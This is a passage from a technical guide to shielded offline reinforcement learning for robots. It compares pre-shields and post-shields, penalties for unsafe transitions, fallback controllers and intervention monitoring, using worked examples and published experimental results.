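Limiting the maximum in the target to the actions the shield allows matters as much as restricting the policy. If the designer restricts only the policy, a state's estimated value can still be based on a high-value action that the robot can never take there.

A fixed dataset makes the first step easier because it already contains every state that training will use. Even a slow shield is practical. At one second per state, a million states take about 12 days on one processor, and the work is easy to split among several.

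Training still needs either pessimism or a rule that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because the shield does not correct inflated values for permitted actions that are missing from the data. If the actions are continuous, the program can draw candidates from a model of the recorded behaviour, discard those the shield blocks and choose the remaining one with the highest estimated value.

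In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, Cai, Zhang and Wang apply a similar restriction to training that starts with recorded data and continues with live data. Their learner can optimize freely for reward, while a separate component replaces forbidden actions and keeps the value updates safe.

### A fork before the short route

Suppose the robot from the route example first comes to a fork. If it turns right, it takes the long route and earns 8. If it turns left, it reaches the entrance of the short route, where it can still turn back, but would then earn only 5 because of the lost time. The shield blocks the short route because the dataset holds only 200 trips by it, too few to show that the risk is low enough.

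If none of the 200 trips ended in a fall, the network values the short route at 10 and the robot turns left. A post-shield stops the robot at the entrance, so it turns back and earns 5 on every trip. With a pre-shield, the maximum used in training excludes the short route, so the network values the left turn at only 5. The robot then turns right and earns 8.

| Training | Recorded falls | Penalty | Learned value of the short route | Interventions per trip | Reward per trip |
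|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-shield | 0 | Any | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Post-shield | 1 | 300 | 8.45 | 1 | 5 |
| Post-shield | 1 | 1,000 | 4.95 | 0 | 8 |
| Pre-shield | Any | Any | Not used | 0 | 8 |

With one recorded fall, a penalty above 390 makes the network turn right, so the post-shield doesn't need to correct it. A heavy penalty can recover the reward that a post-shield would otherwise lose, but only if the record contains a fall. The pre-shield earns 8 in every case because it doesn't learn about the danger from the recorded falls.

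### Recorded unsafe transitions and the penalty

During pre-shielded training, neither the policy nor the target uses the value of a blocked action. If the values are stored in a table, the designer can delete every recorded transition that begins with a blocked action without changing the resulting policy. The designer can also delete transitions that begin outside the viable set, since a correct shield never lets the robot get there.

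Deleting the falls from the training data can improve a neural network's other value estimates. In the ledge example, one fall at 0 metres distorted the whole fitted line. If the shield blocks driving at 0 metres, the designer can leave that trip out. The other ten trips all earned 8, so the line becomes flat and the errors disappear, including the overestimate at 12 metres. Some algorithms perform worse without the falls, as CQL did in the walking task, so the designer should compare results with and without them.

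Unsafe transitions that begin with an action the shield permits have to stay in the data. A shield with a risk limit permits some dangerous actions, and deleting the accidents that follow would make those actions look harmless. If the shield is supposed to prevent every unsafe event, such a transition contradicts the shield's model, and the designer needs to correct the model before training.

If the shield is exact and rules out every unsafe event, the robot never incurs the penalty, so the designer can set it to zero. A penalty can still be useful when the shield allows actions below a risk limit. In the example with ten shortcuts, the shield permitted all of them, although each had a 4 per cent risk of a fall. If each shortcut earns 1 point more than its detour, a penalty above 25 points for a fall is enough to make the network take the detours.

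A penalty can also compensate for errors in a learned shield, because the network then proposes fewer dangerous actions. But if the network and the shield were trained on the same recorded falls, the two protections are not independent, and both are likely to miss a hazard that isn't in the record.

The designer can also apply a penalty to every recorded action that the shield would block, whether or not it led to an accident. In the fork example, all 200 trips by the short route would incur this penalty, whereas falls happen on only one trip in a hundred. A penalty of just over 2 would therefore be enough to make the network turn right, compared with 190 for a penalty on falls. This method needs no recorded falls and works with ordinary training software.

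### Choosing the substitute action

When a post-shield rejects an action, it may permit several others. In the cruise-control task of Brorholt and colleagues, a car can accelerate, keep its speed or decelerate. If it is standing still behind another car, the shield may block acceleration but permit the other two.

The experiment compared four ways of choosing the substitute action. The agent had trained for 12,000 episodes in a simulator with a penalty of 10 for a crash. The program then spent another 4,000 episodes learning which substitutes to use. A lower cost means the car did better at following closely.

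| Substitute action | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Permitted action the agent values most | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield, for comparison | 6,912 | – |

The best rule for choosing substitutes lowered the cost by 5 per cent, while the pre-shield lowered it by 39 per cent. Even with the best substitutes, the car still followed a policy that had learned to rely on forbidden actions. Minimising cost also raised the number of interventions by 29 per cent, probably because the substitutes kept the car close to the one in front, where the shield soon had to act again.

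The pre-shielded agents also did better than the post-shielded ones in the other tasks. For the bouncing ball, the pre-shielded strategy was much simpler and training converged faster, because the agent didn't have to learn what to do in unsafe regions.

The cruise-control table covers only a light penalty. Brorholt and colleagues also plotted the interventions for agents trained with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, but they did not describe in their discussion how the count changed. A heavier penalty should reduce interventions if it teaches the agent to avoid the blocked actions. In the fork example, the count drops from one per trip to zero when the penalty passes 390 if one fall was recorded, but stays at one per trip for any penalty if no falls were recorded.

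When the shield blocks an action, the permitted action with the highest estimated value can be a poor substitute. The offline data may contain few examples of that action, so the network may overestimate its value. The permitted action most common in the data for similar states is a more cautious choice, and a tested emergency action is even better if the danger is close.

In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis, Chen and Nan (2026) use a post-shield that responds to a learned estimate of each action's risk. It keeps the action if the risk is low, adjusts it slightly if the risk is moderate, and hands control to a separate recovery policy if the risk is high. The original policy stays frozen. For two of their three kinds of task, navigating a maze and moving an object past a wall with a robot arm, that policy had learned by imitating expert data.

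In the object-moving task, the number of collision-free runs rose from 9 to 130 out of 150, and task success rose from 90 to 95 per cent. The collision rate fell from 59 to 29 per cent in a medium-sized maze and from 65 to 41 per cent in a large one. These are big improvements, but a robot that collides in 29 per cent of its runs is still unsafe. The risk estimate and the recovery policy kept learning while the robot moved, so the results do not show what a shield trained only on recorded data would achieve.

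### Shielding the behaviour policy first

Many offline algorithms keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. This constraint conflicts with a pre-shield if the behaviour policy often took actions that the shield blocks. Galesloot and colleagues solve the problem by shielding the behaviour policy before they improve it.

The method builds on SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which estimates the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ from the data and changes it only where there is enough evidence. If an action appears in a state no more than a set number of times, such as three, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the estimated $\pi_b$. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear more often.

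The shielded version first gives every blocked action a probability of zero and divides the lost probability equally among the permitted ones:

$$\pi_b^{\text{sh}}(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{|A_{\text{sh}}(s)|}\sum_{a' \notin A_{\text{sh}}(s)} \pi_b(a' \mid s) \quad \text{for } a \in A_{\text{sh}}(s).$$

Here $|A_{\text{sh}}(s)|$ is the number of permitted actions. SPIBB then improves this shielded policy, moving probability only between permitted actions, so the new policy keeps the shield's guarantee. With high probability, every action the new policy can take is within the risk limit, which still applies to each decision rather than to the whole trip.

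Dividing a blocked action's probability equally among the remaining actions can make a rare action common. Suppose that in 100 visits to a junction, the operator took the short route 60 times, took the long route 38 times and waited twice. If the shield blocks the short route, equal division adds 30 percentage points to each of the other actions, raising the long route to 68 per cent and waiting to 32 per cent. Because waiting appears only twice in the data, SPIBB leaves it at 32 per cent, and the robot waits 16 times as often as the operator did. Dividing the probability in proportion to the recorded choices would give waiting only 5 per cent.

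Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four small environments:

- Random MDPs have 50 states with random transitions, including five traps.
- In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, as long as it does not go over.
- In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a slippery eight-by-eight grid without sliding into a hole.
- In a simplified Pacman game, the agent has to cross a maze while avoiding two ghosts that move at random.

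For each experiment, the researchers generated a dataset with a behaviour policy that mixed sensible and random actions. They trained the new policies on it and calculated how well those policies would do in the true environment. They repeated this 1,000 times and reported the average over all runs and over the worst ten. Besides SPIBB, they tested DUIPI, an algorithm that lowers the value of actions with uncertain outcomes.

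With small datasets, both algorithms did better with the shield than without it, on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs, where the difference was generally larger. In Pacman, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well, so the shield did not prevent the algorithms from finding good policies.

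This comparison comes close to testing whether a penalty is enough. Unsafe states had a negative reward in all four environments, so the unshielded algorithms were already learning from a penalty in a fixed dataset. Adding a shield helped most when data was scarce. In Frozen Lake with small datasets, neither group of policies reached the goal, but the shielded policies avoided the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions.

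Some of the improvement with the shield may come from information that the unshielded algorithms lacked, since the designer specified for the shield which transitions were possible and which states were unsafe. The safety results are also based mainly on reward. A negative average reward proves that a policy can reach an unsafe state, so the shielded policies were not completely safe in random MDPs with little data, where their average was slightly below zero. A positive average doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because rewards from successful runs can outweigh the penalties.

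More data also made the shielded behaviour policy worse in some environments. As the intervals narrowed, more actions fell within the fixed risk limit of 0.2, or 0.01 in Pacman, so the shield permitted riskier behaviour. A designer who wants the shield to stay as cautious as it was with less data has to lower the limit as the dataset grows.

### When a shield costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield need not reduce the reward below that of the best policy that never causes an unsafe event, even though the shield takes options away.

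Their theorem treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent may propose any action $a$ in state $s$, and the shield carries out $\phi(s,a)$. A perfect shield leaves an action unchanged if it is certain to keep the system in the viable set, and replaces any other action with one that is. The possible results of $\phi$ are therefore exactly the permitted actions, which means that

$$\max_a Q(s,\phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{sh}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

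The left side is the best an agent can do in the shielded environment, and the right side is the best a safe policy can do in the original one. Because the two sides are equal in every state, the recursive equations for the optimal values are identical and have the same solution. An agent that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in the shielded environment therefore also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward, as long as the same shield stays in place.

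The theorem does not guarantee that a shielded policy earns as much reward as an unrestricted one. In the route example, a perfect shield forces the robot to take the long route and earn 8, while the short route earns an average of 9.9 before any penalty. If the owner accepts one fall in two hundred trips, the robot could take the short route half the time and earn an average of 8.95 before any penalty, 0.95 more per trip than with the shield.

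The shield must also allow every safe action. If the short route were perfectly safe but the shield blocked it for lack of data, the robot would lose 2 points on every trip. The theorem also assumes that every run starts in the viable set, that rewards are bounded and that the environment does not change over time. Most shields made from recorded data would not meet these conditions, because they block too much or too little.

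The theorem applies to any nearly optimal policy for the shielded environment, whatever method produced it, but the fixed dataset used in offline training may not contain enough information to find one. The theorem does not cover a policy trained without the shield. In the fork example, the post-shielded robot earned 5, although the best safe policy earned 8.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls in one task, and drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall in the other. They compared two learned shields. One used a network's estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop.

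Over five random seeds, the simulating shield allowed no violations during training in either task. The shield that relied on the network allowed some, but fewer than the two unshielded methods. One of these methods limited expected cost, and the other ended each run at the first violation. The shielded policies matched or exceeded the reward of both, and on the circle task the simulating shield led to a clearly higher reward.

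These results support the theorem, but they don't compare a shield with a heavy penalty, because neither unshielded method used a heavy penalty. The car could also collect new experience in a simulator. The policy behind the shields had trained there for 2 million steps, while the comparison between methods used 100,000 to 150,000. The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policies. A designer with only recorded data cannot train a shield this way.

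Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect shields and keep to safe actions, shielded training can produce a policy that no safe opponent can exploit. In a simulated game between four-legged robots, their shielded policies won more often than policies from eight other safe learning methods. They stress that the shield must be the same in training and in use.

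### Removing the shield

Having to keep the same shield is a serious condition, since a shield can fail or someone may switch it off. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured how policies trained under a shield behave without one. Their agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield calculated the probability that each move would lead to a collision within a limited number of steps and blocked moves above a risk limit.

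One agent trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that only blocked moves. Two more trained with an "informed shield", which also gives a reward of −100 for each blocked move. All four agents lost 100 points for losing a game. The reward function encouraged them to take risks by trying to cut off the other snake. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict shield with a risk limit of 0.01.

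| Training | Average reward, no shield | Wins, no shield | Average reward, strict shield | Wins, strict shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Shield, risk limit 0.01 | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.01 | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.5 | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

When the agents played without a shield, the one that had trained without it won the most games. In tests during training, it also caused fewer collisions than the others. The reward of −100 for each blocked move narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a second set of agents, whose rewards encouraged more cautious play, those trained with a shield also caused more collisions when they played without it.

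Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an informed shield penalizes moves that might lead to a collision some steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn the actual danger. A shielded agent also gets little practice in near-collision situations, so it may not learn how to escape them.

With the strict shield in place, no agent lost through a collision and the differences in wins almost disappeared. Chance would typically change a count near 913 by about 9 games, so the range from 906 to 925 doesn't show that a pre-shield was better than a post-shield. In an earlier experiment with a simpler learner and the shield kept in place, the agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the agent trained without it. The benefit of a pre-shield therefore varies greatly, even in the same game.

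All these agents learned by playing. An offline learner can avoid part of the problem because a pre-shield does not remove accidents already in the dataset. The designer can keep the unsafe transitions, penalize them, and keep training the values of blocked actions, while excluding those actions from the maximum in the target. In states with no permitted action, such as those on the wet ramp, the maximum must include all actions so that the penalty can reach the decision to drive onto the ramp.

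If the unsafe transitions stay in the training data and the shield later fails, the network at least has low values for actions that led to recorded falls. Those values are still calculated as if the shield will work from the next step onward, so they may understate the danger. Keeping the unsafe transitions also brings back the risk that the penalty will distort the values of safe actions. The designer has to choose between a network that is more accurate while the shield works and one that is safer if it fails.

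### Sepsis treatment

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combines offline training with a shield. It takes four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. The training method combines CPQ, which treats unrecorded actions as unsafe, with another offline algorithm and uses a multiplier to discourage constraint violations. A post-shield then checks each proposed treatment against clinical guidelines.

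The evaluation used ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark derived from anonymised hospital records, with five random seeds. Without the shield, the policy had a violation rate of 22.88 per cent, the lowest of the methods compared. The shield reduced it to 0.41 per cent. On this benchmark, training with a penalty on violations was far from enough to make the policy safe, even with a multiplier that could adjust the penalty's size.

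The shield changed about 21 per cent of the policy's decisions. If a patient's treatment involves ten decisions and the changes are independent, about 91 per cent of patients would receive at least one treatment that the network did not choose. The network's value estimates are calculated as if it will make all the later decisions, so they no longer describe what would happen to most patients. A pre-shield would let the network take the guidelines into account in its planning from the beginning.

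The low violation rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. The shield enforces guidelines, and the evaluation counts violations of constraints taken from guidelines, so a large reduction is almost guaranteed by design. Following guidelines does not necessarily help the patient. Zhang and Mi report a survival rate of 78.4 per cent for the policy without the shield, but that figure may not hold once the shield changes a fifth of the decisions. No patient received treatment from the system, and a benchmark can leave out things a doctor would notice.

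Other medical work has used both approaches. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* describes diabetes and sepsis policies with a rule that enforces hard constraints when they choose a treatment, much like a post-shield. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* restricts training to regions that clinicians' decisions support, which is closer to a pre-shield.

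### Choosing between the procedures

A pre-shield is usually the better choice if the shield is ready before training and will stay in place afterwards. The network can then plan around the blocked actions, which made a large difference in the cruise-control task. The advantage should be greatest when a blocked action comes at the end of a long approach, as at the fork, because the robot would otherwise make the whole approach before the shield stopped it.

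The designer should first count how often the permitted actions appear in the data. If the behaviour policy nearly always took an action that the shield blocks, the data may contain little evidence about the alternatives. A pre-shielded learner then has to choose among actions it has little data on, and it may do no better than a post-shield with a simple, tested substitute action.

A post-shield suits a network that the designer cannot retrain, for example because another company supplied it. It is also more convenient if the rules change often. A hospital that updates its guidelines can replace a post-shield immediately, whereas a network pre-shielded under the old rules would need retraining. The new shield could still run on top of that network in the meantime.

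The number of interventions indicates how much there is to gain from retraining, because a trip without an intervention is the same with or without the post-shield. If the shield intervenes on one trip in a thousand, and an intervention can reduce a trip's reward by at most 10, the shield lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, and retraining to recover that loss is hardly worthwhile. If the shield changes a fifth of all decisions, as in the sepsis study, the designer has a strong reason to try a pre-shield.

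If the robot might have to operate without its shield, the designer should keep the recorded accidents and the penalty in training, whichever procedure they use. In this case, the Snake results favour training the network without the shield and adding a post-shield for normal operation. That network may earn less reward than a pre-shielded one while the shield works, but it is less likely to depend on the shield to avoid accidents.

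## Checking the combined system before and during deployment

Whether the designer chose a pre-shield or a post-shield, the combined system is only as safe as the shield's assumptions. The guarantee holds only if

- the shield's model includes everything the environment can do,
- the shield receives the correct current state,
- at least one permitted action exists in every state the system can reach,
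- the shield answers before the action is due, and
- the designer has listed every unsafe state.

### A model that leaves out an outcome

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield guarantees safety only within its model of the environment. In the ledge model, for example, a robot one cell from the edge at speed 2 is in the viable set, because it can brake to speed 1 and then stop. If its wheels slip on a wet floor and its speed stays at 2, it goes over the edge, even though the shield permitted every action it took.

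*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that some modelling errors matter more than others. If the shield only has to avoid unsafe states, its model must contain every transition that can occur, but the probabilities can be wrong, and extra transitions only make the shield stricter. If the shield also has to keep the goal within reach, extra transitions do harm, because a transition that doesn't exist could make a dead end look acceptable.

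The software can check the model at every step by testing whether the new state is one the model allows. A single state outside that set shows that the model or a sensor is wrong, even if no accident follows. If the model is wrong, the designer has to add the missing transition and recompute the shield. If the revised ledge model lets braking fail at any time, the robot can only stand still. The designer may then have to limit how many failures in a row the model allows, as with the pedestrian's movements.

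### A wrong or late observation

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shielded a simulated robot that detects obstacles by lidar, which measures distances in a fixed set of directions. To test the shield on a dangerous network, they withheld the lidar readings from a trained network but not from the shield. The robot collided in 78 per cent of runs without a shield and in about 1 per cent with the full shield. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and suggest adding more lidar sensors.

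Late readings cause similar errors. Suppose they arrive one step late while the robot drives towards the ledge at speed 2. The shield receives a distance of 6 cells when the robot is 4 cells away. It would allow the robot to speed up to 3, because a robot 6 cells away would still have 3 cells in which to brake. But this robot would end up 1 cell from the edge, too close to stop at that speed.

One remedy is to track every state the robot might be in and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. If the delay can be zero or one step, the robot may be 6 or 4 cells away, so the shield blocks the acceleration. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) presents shields that guarantee safety despite delays. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes how to build them by adding the worst-case delay to the safety game, and tests such shields in a driving simulator where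 cars have to avoid pedestrians and other cars at intersections.

Carr and colleagues handle hidden information in general by tracking the set of states the robot could be in. Their program updates the set after each action and observation, and the shield permits an action only if the robot can stay safe from every state that might follow. The same action must be safe in all the possible states, because the robot cannot tell which one it is in. For example, if fog hides whether a ledge is on the left or the right, the robot would be safe turning away from the ledge but does not know which way that is.

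Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid tasks, three of which had a penalty of 1,000 for failure. Across 5,000 episodes, agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with a shield had none. Giving an agent the set of possible states but no shield did not make it safe. These agents learned by trial and error, and some never found a good policy, so the results do not show that a penalty of 1,000 was too small.

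In operation, the designer should look for conflicting sensors, old timestamps, and collisions that happened without an intervention.

### States with no permitted action

If a shield blocks every action, it has nothing to offer as a substitute. Kim and colleagues call a shield proper if this can never happen. Let $o$ be the current observation, $h$ the shield's memory of recent steps and $\varphi$ the safety rules. The requirement is

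$$\forall o,h\ \ \exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h).$$

Logicians call this property realizability, and a program can check it before deployment if the designer supplies the relevant equations of motion.

Kim and colleagues' robot needed a memory because one of its rules, meant to prevent loops, forbade it to repeat a recent action in the same position. Two actions counted as the same if they fell into the same cell of a grid, so a coarse grid and a long memory could rule out every action that the collision rule still allowed. Before running the formal check, the team tested nine versions for 500 episodes each and counted the episodes in which the shield found no permitted action.

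| Length of memory | Action grid size 3 | Action grid size 5 | Action grid size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The version with a memory of 100 and a grid size of 30 passed every test, but the formal check showed that it could still run out of permitted actions. By the 3/N rule, 500 failure-free episodes rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 per cent.

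*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for shields built from uncertain models. A policy that obeys the shield will always have a permitted action if every possible transition from a permitted action leads to a state where the shield permits at least one action. The ledge shield meets this condition because its designer deleted every state without a safe action.

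Learned shields usually lack such a proof. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) add a learned shield to a network with frozen parameters. The shield subtracts an action's predicted future cost from the remaining budget to get a safety margin. They prove that the best margin available at the next step is at least the current action's margin minus two error terms, one for the cost estimate and one for the predicted next state. For example, if the errors add up to 0.1 per step and the shield always chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost, a margin of 3 takes at least 30 steps to fall to zero.

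When no action fits the budget, the strict version of this shield also takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Kwon and colleagues describe the margin as a risk signal, not a certificate. In their tests, the shield mostly exceeded the budget when the budget was near zero, the setting closest to requiring every run to be safe.

### A shield that answers too slowly

Corsi and colleagues measured how much their shield slowed the five networks in which verification had found unsafe inputs. The shield prevented all collisions, but running a network with it took 31 to 40 times as long as running the network alone. Most of this time went into checking actions that the shield then left unchanged.

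Their remedy, verification-guided shielding, lets the robot carry out the network's action without calling the shield in input regions where a verifier has proved that the network obeys the safety rules. The shield checks actions everywhere else. The simple two-dimensional world had about 60,000 unsafe regions, and searching such a long list at every step takes time, so Corsi and colleagues merged neighbouring regions. Merging sometimes added safe areas to the list, which leads to unnecessary shield calls but does not weaken the guarantee.

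| Task | Steps checked, full shield | Running time, full shield | Steps checked, guided shield | Running time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple world | 100% | 31 to 40 times | 29 to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Navigation | 100% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1 to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The running times are multiples of the time without a shield. The navigation task again has only a statistical assurance.

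A robot can miss deadlines even when these averages are within the limit. Suppose a network needs 1 millisecond per decision, the full shield raises this to 40, and the robot has to decide every 20 milliseconds. Verification-guided shielding might reduce the average to 14 milliseconds, but a step that calls the shield still takes about 40. The designer therefore has to measure the slowest response. A table computed in advance avoids most of the delay, and a timer can start an emergency action if the shield has not responded in time. Retraining the network changes its outputs, so the verifier has to check the regions again.

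### Hazards missing from the list

A shield prevents only what its rules forbid. Kim and colleagues' network without lidar readings reached its target in 22 per cent of runs on its own and in 40 per cent with a shield against collisions. In most of the remaining runs, the robot moved back and forth until time ran out, because no rule forbade that. Adding a rule against such loops raised the success rate to 47 per cent, and choosing the permitted action closest to the network's proposal raised it to 69 per cent.

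Running out of time is harmless in a simulator, so the shield's rules may not cover it, but a real robot that gets stuck on a level crossing is in danger. Such an omission shows up as harm or a near miss that the shield does not flag. To find it, the designer needs incident reports, complaints or sensors that do not depend on the shield's definition of "unsafe". Before deployment, someone who did not write the rules should also check them for missing hazards.

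### Fallback controllers

If the shield finds no permitted action or misses its deadline, another component has to take over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) adapts an older design called Simplex for neural networks. In Simplex, a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable one when the next action would lead to a state where the simple controller could no longer guarantee safety.

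One of the test systems was a simulated rover whose fallback controller applies the brakes. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 20 centimetres to stop. The designers added a 20-centimetre safety distance, plus 1 centimetre for obstacles that stick out between the sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore has to take over before the nearest obstacle is within 41 centimetres.

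In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until a person re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network once the rover has 81 centimetres of clear space. The gap between this distance and the one that triggers the fallback prevents control from switching back and forth at every step.

A fallback that acts too late cannot undo some kinds of harm. In a simulated artificial pancreas, the fallback turns off the insulin pump, but it cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. It therefore needs a good model of the patient so that it can act before an excessive dose. The rover's fallback depends on correct distance readings and a correct braking distance, so it needs its own tests on wet floors and with faulty sensors.

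### Substitute actions that lead outside the data

When the shield replaces an action from a network trained offline, the robot may also enter a state that the dataset does not contain. The network may then propose a poor action, so the shield may have to intervene again and take the robot even further from the data.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this with two networks controlling a real robot arm, which had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The networks learned by imitating 200 recorded demonstrations per task, not from rewards. Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of demonstrations, with 20 runs for each result.

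| Demonstrations | Shield | Runs without a collision | Runs with safe task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 100% | 5 to 40% |
| Varied paths, with no obstacle in the way | Yes | 100% | 65 to 75% |
| Different paths around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75 to 90% |

When the network was trained on demonstrations of direct paths, the shield prevented every collision, but the arm usually failed at its task. Varied demonstrations mostly solved this problem without increasing the amount of data. The shield was still needed, because without it, networks trained on the two kinds of varied demonstrations avoided collisions in only 80 and 65 per cent of runs in the sponge task.

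Huang and colleagues did not count interventions, but a simple model shows how they can multiply. Suppose the shield intervenes on a share $p$ of steps in familiar states, and each intervention takes the robot into unfamiliar ones. There the shield intervenes on a share $q$ of steps, and the robot returns to familiar states with probability $r$ per step. The long-run intervention rate is

$$\frac{p\,(r+q)}{p+r}.$$

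With $p = 0.01$, $q = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$, the rate is 3.6 per cent. If the robot returns more slowly, with $r = 0.02$, the rate rises to 10.7 per cent. A designer who only runs the shield on states from the dataset would expect 1 per cent. Finding the real rate requires running the network and the shield together in a simulator or in supervised trials.

A heavier penalty can lower $p$ if the data contain examples of the danger, but it adds no information about unfamiliar states. More varied data can lower $q$ and raise $r$. The shield can also brake along the planned path, which keeps the robot in familiar states. Huang and colleagues point out that this fails when the robot has to leave the path to get around an obstacle.

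### What the intervention rate can mean

The designer first needs to measure the normal rate of interventions in supervised trials, broken down by place, weather and type of hazard. Interventions are not independent if one leads to the next, so it helps to count groups of linked interventions as well.

A sudden rise in interventions means something has changed. A robot that normally has 20 separate groups of interventions a day will rarely have 35 by chance. If the rise affects every robot after an update, the new software is the likely cause, while a rise on one robot suggests a faulty sensor or worn brakes. A rise in one place may come from a new obstacle or a wet floor. If the number of groups stays the same but the groups get longer, the network is probably having trouble recovering after a substitution. Until the designer knows the cause, the robot should slow down or stop, because the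 change may also have broken one of the shield's assumptions.

If the shield keeps blocking a high share of actions, the network may be poor, it may have learned without the shield's restrictions, or the shield may be too strict. Blocked actions would not always have caused an accident. Corsi and colleagues' shield replaced 5 to 11 per cent of actions, although the same networks had collision rates below 1 per cent without it. The designer can replay a sample of blocked actions in a simulator to see how many lead to harm. If many do, the network needs retraining, but if few do, more data or a more accurate model may allow a less strict shield.

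An intervention rate of zero is the hardest to interpret. The network may have learned to avoid danger, or the robot may not have met any. The shield may be disconnected, or its rules may omit the hazard. A robot that hardly moves also needs no interventions. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, agents without a shield learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach, and never went to the goal. The designer can detect this by measuring task success as well as interventions. To check that the shield works, the designer can send it a dangerous action while the motors are off and confirm that the shield blocks it.

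Even a long period without interventions is a weak reason to remove the shield. When Carr and colleagues switched theirs off suddenly after 1,000 training episodes, the agents averaged 502 violations after learning. When they phased it out gradually, the average was 5. The gradual method let the agents experience some penalties while the shield still blocked most dangerous actions. An offline learner cannot get this experience because it trains on a fixed dataset.

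### Using logged interventions in the next round of training

For each intervention, the log should contain the state, the proposed action, the substitute, the result, the reason for blocking, and the versions of the network and the shield. The result should be stored as the outcome of the substitute, not of the proposed action. Suppose the network proposes driving forward off a ledge, the shield brakes, and the robot receives a reward of 0. If the software stores that 0 as the result of driving forward, the new data will make the ledge look harmless. If 99 successful interventions were recorded this way alongside one real fall with a penalty of 1,000, the average reward for driving forward would be −10 instead of −1,000.

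Even when substitutes are correctly labelled, the network learns little from them about its own mistakes. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that many different unsafe proposals can lead to the same substitute, so the result is the same whichever of them the network made. Phan and colleagues saw this effect in networks trained to balance a pendulum. Those trained with the substitutes still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with a penalty on their own blocked proposals did so in none.

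The same kind of penalty worked for the rover. Phan and colleagues gave each blocked proposal a reward of −20,000 and retrained the network while the fallback was in control. Out of 1,000 test runs, the number that triggered the fallback fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. A heavy penalty can work well, then, when it applies to every blocked proposal. But the rover's network kept collecting new experience, so the experiment did not test the method on a fixed dataset.

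For each intervention, the designer of an offline system can add one record with the substitute action and its real result, and another with the blocked action and a penalty. The designer should mark the second record as the shield's prediction, not an observed accident, so that they can remove it later if the shield was too strict. A pre-shielded learner does not need the second record.

Older unsafe and near-miss records should stay in the dataset if the network or a learned shield depends on them. *FAITH* (2026), a method that trains a policy together with its shield, keeps such transitions so that the shield still guards against earlier dangers as the policy changes. It also runs the backup policy on some trajectories, which makes that policy's value estimates more reliable. The designer of an offline system could likewise run the fallback controller in supervised trials to record how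 the robot recovers from unfamiliar states.

### Acceptance checklist

The designer should complete this checklist before the first deployment. After a change to any part, the designer has to repeat the checks for that part and for the combined system.

| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The dataset covers the relevant hazards, or the designer has listed those it does not cover | Counts of runs, unsafe events and near misses for each region, and checks of labels and recording endings |
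| Penalty | The penalty reduces unsafe events without stopping the robot from doing its task | Results with no penalty, the chosen penalty and a larger one, each with several random seeds |
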